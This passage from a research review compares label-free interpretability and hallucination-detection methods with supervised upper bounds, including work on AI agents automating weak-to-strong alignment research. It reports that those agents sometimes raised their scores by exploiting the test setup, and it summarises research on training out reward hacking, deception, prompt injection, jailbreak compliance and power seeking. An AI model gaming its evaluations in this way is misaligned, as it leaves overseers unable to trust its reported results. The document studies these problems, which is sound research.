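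| Separator vector, few labels and unlabelled answers | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Separator vector, all labels | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

When trained on a few labelled answers and many unlabelled ones, the separator vector comes within 0.013 to 0.032 of its fully supervised version. Much of this performance comes from the few labels alone. Adding the unlabelled answers closes between 50% and 72% of the gap between the version trained only on those labels and the fully supervised one.

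The choice of oracle matters here too. On NQ Open, HaloScope recovers 99% of the gap between chance and SAPLMA, but only 45% of the gap between chance and the fully labelled separator vector, which changes the activations as well as reading them. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025), the supervised "Ceiling" beats SAPLMA because it uses activations from when the model checks a statement, rather than from the statement itself.

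HaloScope and the separator vector were both scored against imperfect gold labels, which count an answer as true if BLEURT, a similarity measure, rates it close enough to the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) warns that labels based on word overlap make detectors look much better than they are, and that answer length can predict such labels about as well as a complex detector. The problem may be smaller here, because BLEURT goes beyond word overlap and Park and colleagues report that the separator vector also works with GPT-4o as the judge.

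### When the supervised detector loses

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a logistic regression trained on 400 labelled questions per dataset, using the model's final activations. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for the supervised baseline. The baseline scored lower than semantic entropy even when its training and test questions came from the same dataset, and lower still when they came from different ones.

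The supervised baseline's loss to semantic entropy on the same dataset has little to do with the value of labels. Semantic entropy uses ten extra answers that the baseline does not use, and the baseline has to fit thousands of weights to 400 examples. A classifier trained with labels on both the activations and the ten answers would give a better upper bound. Farquhar and colleagues take the result as a sign that arbitrary answers are a principal kind of error, because the baseline lost even though it could in theory detect other kinds too. But a weak baseline would explain the result equally well.

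Kossen and colleagues made a more even comparison. Their semantic entropy probe is a linear classifier trained to predict from a single answer's activations whether the question has high or low semantic entropy. Training it requires sampling ten answers per question, but not knowing which answers are right. The correctness probe they compared it with has the same form and the same number of training examples, 2,000 for short answers and 1,000 for long ones.

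When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two probes did about equally well. The average difference ranged from 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe to 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe, depending on the model and answer length. When they came from different datasets, the entropy probe did better in all six settings, by 0.022 to 0.105. Neither probe matched full semantic entropy, which takes about ten times as much compute.

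Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, so it may be easier to read from the activations than correctness, which also depends on the outside world. The correctness probe may also learn which subjects the model is good at in one dataset, which doesn't help much on another. Entropy probes can take shortcuts too. On a biology dataset, the probe could apparently predict entropy well just by recognising yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers.

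### An upper bound for one distribution only

A supervised oracle is an upper bound only for the kind of data it was trained on. Let A_P(h) be the accuracy of a classifier h on data from a distribution P. With enough labels from P, training finds a classifier h_P that does at least about as well as any other of the same form:

A_P(h_P) ≥ A_P(h).

That includes any classifier a label-free method finds. But the inequality does not constrain A_Q(h_P), the accuracy of the same oracle on another distribution Q.

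For example, suppose a detector can use one of two cues. The model's uncertainty predicts errors with 75% accuracy everywhere. The question's subject predicts them with 85% accuracy in the training set, where the model happens to be good at history and bad at chemistry, but with only 50% accuracy elsewhere. Supervised training picks the subject. A label-free method based on uncertainty is then 10 points less accurate than the supervised detector on the original dataset and 25 points more accurate on a new one, even though every label was correct.

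Probes for harmful prompts can fail even more badly. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that was 99.4% accurate on data similar to its training data but detected none of the harmful prompts in another dataset.

This is why a label-free method needs two supervised references when its users won't have labels for the target data:

- An oracle trained on the target data shows how much better a detector could do there.
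- An oracle trained on the labels that a user would really have, perhaps from another dataset, shows whether the label-free method is worth using.

Le and colleagues used the same pair of references to measure separately how much performance drops from changing datasets and from using weak labels. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detectors, recommends reporting the source of supervision with every score, because more supervision often improves a detector's accuracy on familiar data but makes it transfer less well to other data.

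The source of the labels matters for the separator vector, which scored 0.840 on TriviaQA with labels from TriviaQA but 0.798 with labels from TruthfulQA. HaloScope's transfer test is easier because Du and colleagues took the directions from one dataset but still trained the classifier on unlabelled answers from the other.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* compares about 1,500 probes with a reference, the best probe trained on each target dataset. The best transferred probe reached 92.8% of the reference accuracy on average. This ratio doesn't subtract chance accuracy, so if the reference is 90% accurate on a balanced yes-or-no task, random guessing reaches 56% of the reference accuracy.

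### What newer tests found

In the most thorough retest, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes, keeping the training set at 1,800 examples while making it less and less like the test data. They measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio, which describes how much the average quality of the answers improves as a user rejects the most doubtful ones. The ratio is 0 for rejecting at random and 1 for rejecting in the best possible order, so it is a kind of gap recovered, with perfect knowledge as the upper bound.

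The table compares SAPLMA on middle-layer activations with the most competitive label-free method found, which uses the probability the model gave its answer. The middle column covers four kinds of mismatch between training and test data.

| Answers and model | SAPLMA, target data | SAPLMA, other data | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Short, Gemma-2-9B | 0.58 | 0.11 to 0.35 | 0.64 |
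| Long, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Long, Gemma-2-9B | 0.32 | −0.05 to 0.10 | −0.10 |

For short answers from Llama, the label-free method is slightly worse than the probe trained on the target data, but clearly better than one trained on other data. It is therefore the better choice when there are no labels for the target data. If it had been compared only with the target-trained probe, it would have looked like the worse choice.

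For long answers, the target-trained probe shows that the activations contain useful information, but neither the label-free method nor the transferred probes extract much of it. The label-free method would therefore need to extract very little to beat a transferred probe.

Stacey and colleagues also combined the two approaches, giving more weight to the answer's probability the farther the answer's activations were from the training data. On short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on the target data and 0.57 to 0.61 under the four mismatches. On long answers, it did worse than SAPLMA on the target data and little better than chance under the mismatches.

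Changing the source of the labels can affect a probe's score as much as changing the dataset. On long answers from Llama, a probe trained on labels from an automatic consistency measure scored 0.39 when tested against the same measure, while a probe trained on another language model's judgements scored −0.08 on that test. Probes transferred better when the language model's judgements were used for both training and testing, so the near-zero scores in the table partly reflect the choice of labels.

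*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reaches a conclusion more favourable to supervision. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors and found that four of six popular datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these, comparing the texts without using the model gave an AUROC of 0.98. When the model wrote its own answers instead, a supervised probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

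On HaluBench, which doesn't have this flaw, SAPLMA reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B, while HaloScope and semantic entropy probes scored 0.67. But SAPLMA's training examples also came from HaluBench, so its score is a target-trained skyline and doesn't measure how well a transferred probe would do. The HaloScope result is also doubtful, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it as a score based on reconstructing the activations and don't mention the classifier that Du and colleagues train. The text comparison scored 0.77, so wording alone may account for some of SAPLMA's success.

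On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, SAPLMA scored 0.46 even when trained on the same dataset. It had only about 400 training examples, so this score is weak evidence that the activations contain nothing useful. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that linear probes often beat the best published detectors on familiar data, but none of the methods it tested did better than chance on other datasets.

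More complex probes don't seem to be the solution. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that regularised logistic regression makes much of the complexity of recent probes unnecessary. Stacey and colleagues found that the choice of layer affected transfer more than newer probe designs did.

Label-free methods remain competitive on newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), they led or tied for the lead on six of seven datasets with GPT-5.4. Measuring disagreement between sampled answers often caught different errors than measuring uncertainty about individual words. Even when all the sampled answers meant the same thing, word-level uncertainty was typically higher for hallucinations on six of the seven datasets. Both signals can fail when a model confidently repeats the same wrong answer.

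## Sparse autoencoder features against supervised probes and fine-tuning

CCS and semantic entropy each measure one property, chosen in advance as a sign of whether an answer is true. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into thousands of features, in the hope that some match concepts people care about. Training it requires no labels, but people often use labels afterward to find the feature they want. The same labels can instead be used to train a probe, and in most experiments the probe has performed better.

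### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that the model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in its activations, and that only a few of them are present in any one text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

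z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features plus a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so most features are zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer active. A popular variant drops the second term and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

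The features come without names. To name one, researchers usually show another language model some texts on which the feature is strongly active and some on which it isn't, and ask what the first group has in common (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Typical answers from early work are "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't reward features for matching human concepts, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare them with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested SAEs on synthetic data made from known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features, though real activations may be easier or harder to decompose.

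### A dictionary built with labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda made the comparison on a real model in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They had GPT-2 Small, an early language model, complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Each sentence is described by three attributes: the name that appears twice, the name that appears once, and which of them comes first.

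They then built a set of features, called a dictionary, from these attributes. The feature for one value v of an attribute is

u(v) = (average activation over sentences with v) − (average activation over all sentences).

An activation is approximately the overall average plus three of these features. To make the model treat Mary as Anna, one subtracts u(Mary) and adds u(Anna). Makelov and colleagues compared each edit with copying in activations from a sentence that contained the other name. The model predicted the same next word under both methods more than 80% of the time.

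This supervised dictionary is a true upper bound for an SAE. Both describe an activation as a sum of a few directions, but only the supervised dictionary is built using the task's attributes. It is slightly less flexible than an SAE because each of its features always has the same strength.

SAEs trained on activations from this task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that appears once, but they needed more features to do it. SAEs trained on ordinary web text did much worse. Often, 32 or more of their features had to be changed to have a noticeable effect, and some edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. They performed only about as well as task-trained SAEs whose feature directions stayed random throughout training. That random dictionary is a sensible floor, so the web-text SAEs closed almost none of the gap between it and the supervised upper bound.

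For each sentence, a search picked the SAE features that brought the activation closest to the desired one, whether or not they matched the attributes the experimenters had chosen. A mismatch between the features and those attributes is therefore not enough to explain the shortfall. However, Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, and for the name that appears twice, edits could improve little because the model often gave the desired answer without them.

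The supervised dictionary also helped find one cause of the shortfall. An SAE can apparently miss a feature that matters because another feature is slightly larger. In one part of the model, both names affected the output about equally, but the SAEs found many features for one name and few for the other. The supervised features for the better-covered name were slightly larger. When Makelov and colleagues used the supervised dictionary to shrink them, the SAEs found more features for the other name.

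### When the labelled probe is a rival

This kind of skyline requires a short list of attributes that captures everything relevant to the task, and few tasks have such a list. Most researchers compare SAEs with an ordinary supervised probe instead. Whether that probe is an upper bound depends on how they pick the SAE's features.

If researchers pick a sparse autoencoder feature by reading its description, they use no labels for the concept, so a supervised probe on the same activations is an upper bound in the usual sense. If they use labels to pick features or to train a classifier on those features, both methods have the same information about the task. The probe on the raw activations is then a competing method, and either one could perform better.

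Peng and colleagues note that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, which is a reason to expect the SAE to perform worse. This argument holds for the best possible classifiers, because the SAE's features are computed from the activations, so any classifier that uses the features is also a classifier that uses the activations. But it doesn't necessarily hold for linear probes. Suppose a concept is present whenever some activation is above 2 or below −2. No linear probe on that activation can detect the concept, but a linear probe on the SAE's features could if the SAE had one feature for each extreme.

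The argument also doesn't account for the amount of training data. A probe on raw activations has to fit thousands of weights, while an SAE might already have one feature for the right concept, and a few examples would be enough to identify it. SAE probes could therefore do better when labels are scarce or unreliable.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with probes trained on raw activations. It used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. The activations came from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five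 standard methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

Counting wins can be misleading, because if someone tries many SAE probes, a few will win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score on each task. They measured the chosen method's test score, first with only the five standard methods available and then with SAE probes added. If SAE probes add anything useful, the second score should be higher.

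With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding candidates can lower the test score because validation scores are noisy, and each extra candidate is another chance to pick a method that scored well by luck.

Harder conditions didn't help the SAE probes either:

- With as few as 2 training examples, or with anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples in one class, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average.
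- With up to half of the training labels flipped, validation scores were unreliable too, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. It did no better on average.
- On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because they were in another language, logistic regression generalised better.

One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not include this limitation.

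The choice of layer may have favoured the standard methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because those methods did best there. A commenter on their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objects that the model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer but not at another, which would hurt a sparse probe more than an ordinary one. But they also chose the SAEs by average test score, which favours the SAEs.

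Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier report that SAE probes had a slight advantage. That work used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while most probes use only the last token (a word or piece of a word). On 60 of the tasks, switching from the last token to the highest activation raised the share that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that also uses the whole text, learning which tokens to give weight to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

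A more favourable result came from CoLA, a set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. A single SAE feature, an SAE probe with 128 features and logistic regression were about equally accurate when scored against the majority vote. On the sentences that seemed mislabelled, however, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst. A single feature has much less capacity to fit errors in the training labels than a classifier with thousands of weights. But since the overall scores were similar, the single feature must have done worse than the other two methods on the correctly labelled sentences.

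### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a task closer to AI safety. They used probes to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. The test included new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words.

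An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on data like its training data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Combinations of around 20 features fit it and did well on similar data, but were distinctly worse on the new data. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

The linear probe is a competing method here, because the SAE probes used the same labels. Its AUROC of 0.999 also makes it a practical upper bound, since AUROC cannot exceed 1. The experiment could therefore show that the SAE probes were worse or equal, but not that they were better.

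Part of the gap comes from information that the SAE loses. A probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored only 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar data but 0.048 below it on the new data. The rest may arise because the SAEs failed to learn the right features, or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. The linear probe's score can't distinguish between these explanations, because a probe can use information present in the activations even if the model doesn't treat it as one concept.

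Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in a comment that the test provides little evidence about SAEs. Even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into human concepts, he wouldn't necessarily expect a classifier based on a few of those concepts to generalise better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, a member of both the DeepMind team and Kantamneni's, replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that a large gap implies the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. Both points seem right. The result is good evidence against using SAE probes for this task, but weaker evidence that the features are wrong.

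SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Using SAEs to find and remove such shortcuts probably improved the linear probe's score too. The team nevertheless gave SAE research lower priority, citing the comparison with the probe along with other failures.

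### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at detecting whether a text contains a concept and at steering, which means making a model include a concept in what it writes, for example by adding a direction to its activations. The comparison covered two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, the supervised methods could train on 144 examples, half of which contained it.

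A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
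| LoReFT, a trained edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, training a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

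In detection, the linear probe is a supervised upper bound for the SAE feature chosen by its description, without labels. The probe scores 0.245 higher, and choosing the feature with labels closes 91% of that gap. The SAEs therefore had reasonably good features for most concepts, but the descriptions often pointed to the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to bad descriptions.

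Choosing one of about 16,000 features takes up to 14 bits of information, compared with one bit for choosing which output of a CCS probe means "true". That is far less than it takes to fit a probe's weights, but it is still meaningful supervision. The detection task was also easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 when trained on the same labels. The SAE feature chosen with labels closes only 12% of the gap between that classifier and the linear probe.

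The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but scored below both SAE methods at steering, so it is not an upper bound for steering. This is the gap Belinkov described between what correlates with a concept and what the model uses, and it probably also explains why choosing the SAE feature with labels improved detection but not steering.

Full fine-tuning is a better reference for steering. It changes all of the model's weights to make texts containing the concept more likely. Because it can alter the model in more ways than any other method in the table, it should be hard to beat with enough examples. But Wu and colleagues had only 72 positive examples per concept, and limited resources restricted their test to 20 concepts and the smaller model. On that model, full fine-tuning scored 0.68, far above the 0.16 for SAE features but below the 0.71 for both prompting and LoReFT,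 so its score is not an upper bound on what steering can achieve.

The comparison with prompting is more damaging because prompting also used no labelled examples of the concept. Another language model wrote each prompt from the concept's description. Gemma responds well to prompts because it was already trained to follow instructions, but anyone who wants to steer the model can take advantage of that training.

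### Choosing better features for steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute poor steering to the choice of features. Many features respond to a concept in the text without making the model write about it. To find features that affect the output, they first list the 20 words that a feature's direction most promotes. They then strongly amplify the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely those words become. The method requires no labelled examples.

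On the larger Gemma model, the features that did well on this test had average steering scores of 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another. When Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark without selecting features, they got 0.293 and 0.387, so selection improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at the first layer and 1.2 at the second. The improvement is about threefold relative to the AxBench scores for SAEs at these layers, 0.191 and 0.140, but part of that gain appeared in the rerun without selection.

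The new averages probably still overstate how well the SAE performs, because they cover only the concepts whose features passed the test. The fine-tuning scores cover all 500 concepts, including those that are hard to steer. At these layers, LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting scored about 1.07. A fairer comparison would score every method on the same concepts, since the SAE doesn't help someone who needs a concept whose feature failed the test.

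Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions with labels. The labels were tags, such as "baseball", on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Jørgensen and Hansen matched each tag with features that were active on posts with that tag and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but was still worse than prompting.

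The features come from unsupervised training, but this way of finding them is supervised, so the result doesn't show what SAEs can do without labels. The LoRA score also comes from different concepts. Prompting did better on the tags than on the original descriptions, perhaps because tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen would have to train LoRA on the same tags to find out how much of the gap they closed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses labels differently, through a supervised probe. It reports that features similar to the probe's direction tend to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones, and suggests using both.

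### A monitoring test that SAE probes win

The best result for SAE probes comes from *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (April 2025), by Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI. They trained an SAE with about 500,000 features on GPT-4o, a much larger model than Gemma-2-9B, and then trained probes to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews.

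The SAE probes used each feature's highest activation over the whole text, as did the earlier work that Kantamneni and colleagues re-examined. With enough training examples, these probes generally beat probes on the raw activations at the last token. Taking the highest value of each raw activation didn't help, because a single raw activation usually has no clear meaning. For harassment, a probe on as few as ten SAE features was competitive when there was plenty of training data.

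Both kinds of probe used the same labels, so the SAE probes beat a competing supervised method, and that result depends on which methods are compared. Tillman and Mossing did not test probes that learn how much weight to give each token, which cut the SAE probes' wins by more than half in the other study. They also tested an ordinary probe after adding a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence. This worked better than the SAE probes with few labels and about as well with many, though it takes extra computation. The SAE probes also generalised worse than ordinary probes in two of four tests, including from English to other languages.

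Tillman and Mossing do not use a fine-tuned model as an upper bound, but they mention informally that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matches or slightly beats their best methods on harassment and violence. If so, SAE probes may be useful mainly when nobody wants to train a separate model for each task.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but argue that they come from using SAEs for the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, people name a concept in advance, and many other methods work with known concepts. SAEs are more promising for finding unknown concepts. For example, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes work by Movva and colleagues in which a feature for surprise predicted that a news headline would attract more readers, and a feature for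 food safety problems predicted lower restaurant ratings.

Such a search still uses labels (the readership figures and the ratings), but nobody has to label the texts for surprise. A probe trained on the raw activations could estimate how predictable the outcome is, which would be a useful upper bound on the predictive power of the discovered concepts. The probe couldn't show whether the list contains the concepts that matter, because that would require already knowing them.

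Supervised probes can also help with discovery. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, an SAE feature for punctuation led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They then applied an ordinary probe to millions of tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same conclusion. An SAE still offers many separate features to inspect, while a probe provides one direction per set of labels.

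Marks sees more value in sparse autoencoder features when people know which concept is causing trouble but have no data that separate it from the one they want. His example is a model that might output either what people believe is correct or what it has computed to be correct. If the two always coincide in the training data, a supervised probe can't learn the difference, but someone might be able to tell the features apart by inspecting them.

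Marks and his collaborators tried this on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the features that seemed to concern gender, without using gender labels, and the classifier relied on gender less. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so it is unclear whether the approach would succeed where such a simple fix isn't available.

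## Automated research scored by the gap it closes

In the studies described so far, people came up with a method and then measured how close it came to a supervised upper bound. In April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search for methods that would close as much of the gap to that bound as possible. The agents recovered 0.97 of the gap on the dataset they were optimizing for. Their methods had mixed results on other tasks, and one of them showed no clear gain when tried on a production model.

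### Nine agents and a remote scorer

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which Burns and colleagues had studied in 2023. The strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the weak one was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Some test questions came from the same two datasets as the training questions, and the rest from two other benchmarks.

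As in the 2023 study, a score of 0 means that the strong model only matches its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means that it matches a copy of itself trained on gold labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a score of 1 as the best performance the strong model "could possibly deliver", but a single trained copy is not enough to establish that limit.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data, and they shared findings and code. Wen and colleagues removed all gold labels from the workspaces. To test a method, an agent could send predictions to a remote server any number of times, and the server returned the gap recovered.

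Earlier progress on this problem had been slow. When EleutherAI tried several changes to weak-to-strong training, only the confidence term from the 2023 paper showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. Before the agents started, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. The agents could invent methods, while the two researchers had only tuned existing ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate research skill.

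### A truth probe that weights the training examples

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, uses contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free probe that on its own had fallen well short of a labelled one. Here the probe helps decide which of the weak model's labels to trust:

1. It shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders. If the first reply is better in one order, the second is better in the other, so the two versions form a contrast pair.
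2. It trains a CCS probe on every layer and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Of the probe's two possible readings, it picks the one that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. It gives an example a high weight if the probe and the weak label agree and at least one of them is confident. If they disagree, the weight is close to zero.
4. It samples a training set according to these weights and fine-tunes the strong model on it with the weak labels.
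5. It makes small random changes to the fine-tuned weights and moves towards those that make the model more confident and consistent on unlabelled examples.
6. It repeats all this 16 times and combines the 16 models' predictions.

The second step uses the weak labels to choose a reading, whereas Burns and colleagues used the test labels. The weak labels should work for this as long as they are better than chance.

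The fifth step resembles CCS. If p is the probability that the first reply is better, and p′ is the same probability after the replies swap places, the model's score on an example is

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|.

A model that always prefers the first reply has p = p′ = 1 and scores 0, but one that always prefers the longer reply gets the full score of 1, just as arbitrary properties can satisfy the CCS objective. Only the weak labels connect the method to what people prefer, and the overall score of 0.93 doesn't show how much the probe contributes.

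### What a score of 0.97 shows

For a given dataset and pair of models, the floor and the skyline are fixed, so raising the gap recovered is the same as raising accuracy on the test questions. The server computes the score from the hidden labels, so each submission gives the agents a little information about those labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect turn the test set into a validation set. The agents' methods train without gold labels, but the agents chose among the methods using scores computed from gold labels, much as the developers of "unsupervised" parsers had done.

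Choosing the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. Suppose 100 methods all have a true gap recovered of 0.85, and chance shifts each measured score independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.98 on average. Luck of this size can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily make a good method seem to match gold labels. The agents also sometimes raised their scores by exploiting the test setup, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

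The skyline may also be too low. The method that scored 0.93 combines 16 models and averages their predictions over both orders of the replies, which would probably help a model trained on gold labels too. If the floor is 60% and the skyline is 80%, a method that recovers 0.93 of the gap is 78.6% accurate. If the same averaging raised the skyline to 83%, the gap recovered would fall to 0.81.

A score near 1, even if accurate, doesn't show which mistakes the strong model makes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) argues that the dangerous failures are those where the strong model is confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots, and that overall accuracy doesn't reveal them. Two models that recover the same share of the gap could differ greatly in how often they fail this way.

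The search needs gold labels for its scores, so nobody could run it on the tasks that motivate it. How well the winning methods work on new tasks therefore matters much more than the score of 0.97.

### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to checking maths solutions and code. They retuned the settings but did not change the methods. The method that had scored best on chat replies recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, where the best method tuned by people recovered about half as much. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own zero-shot answers, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

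The maths result is strong evidence that at least one method isn't specific to chat data. But both tests used the same small models, so they provide no evidence about larger ones.

Wen and colleagues tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The task was again to judge which replies are more helpful. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both say this tested the most effective method, but according to the research post, the method tested had scored 0.78 in the lab. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the strong model's own preference between the replies. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much.

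Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking for preferences was too simple, since the model only chose between "A" and "B". The trial is weak evidence against the agents' methods in general, because it covered one method and one way of asking. The 0.5-point gain is also hard to interpret without a skyline. If training on gold labels would have added one point, the method recovered half the gap, but if it would have added ten, the method recovered only 5%.

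### Distance to a perfect score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner changed the target to training ten kinds of bad behaviour out of models with two to seven billion parameters. The agents were now based on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to two days, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

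No model trained on gold labels served as the upper bound. Chen and colleagues measured the distance to a perfect score on each benchmark instead. If the untrained model scores b and the trained one scores m, the "safety headroom closed" is

H = (m − b) / (1 − b).

Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents maximised the geometric mean of H across them. This mean is zero if a method fails to improve on any one benchmark, so a method can't succeed by improving on only one. The table gives the results for the best methods.

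| Behaviour | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

A perfect score has real advantages as a bound. It requires no training, it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of oracle, and no method can exceed it. But it may be out of reach. If c is the highest score that any permitted method could achieve on a benchmark, then

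H = [(m − b) / (c − b)] × [(c − b) / (1 − b)].

The first factor is the gap recovered with c as the skyline, and the second is the share of the headroom that is attainable. Suppose a model starts at 0.50 and the best attainable score is 0.63. A method that reaches 0.63 can't do any better, yet it closes only 26% of the headroom. If 1.00 were attainable, the same 26% would mean the method had missed most of the possible improvement. The sycophancy result fits either case, so we can't use it to decide whether to look for a better method or a better model.

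The value of c might be below 1 because a benchmark's labels or its automated judge may be wrong on some examples, or because a small model may lack the necessary ability. Chen and colleagues could estimate c by training the same small model on ideal replies written by people or a stronger model. The agents would still have to work without those replies, but their scores could be compared with a supervised upper bound.

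### When a better score means refusing more

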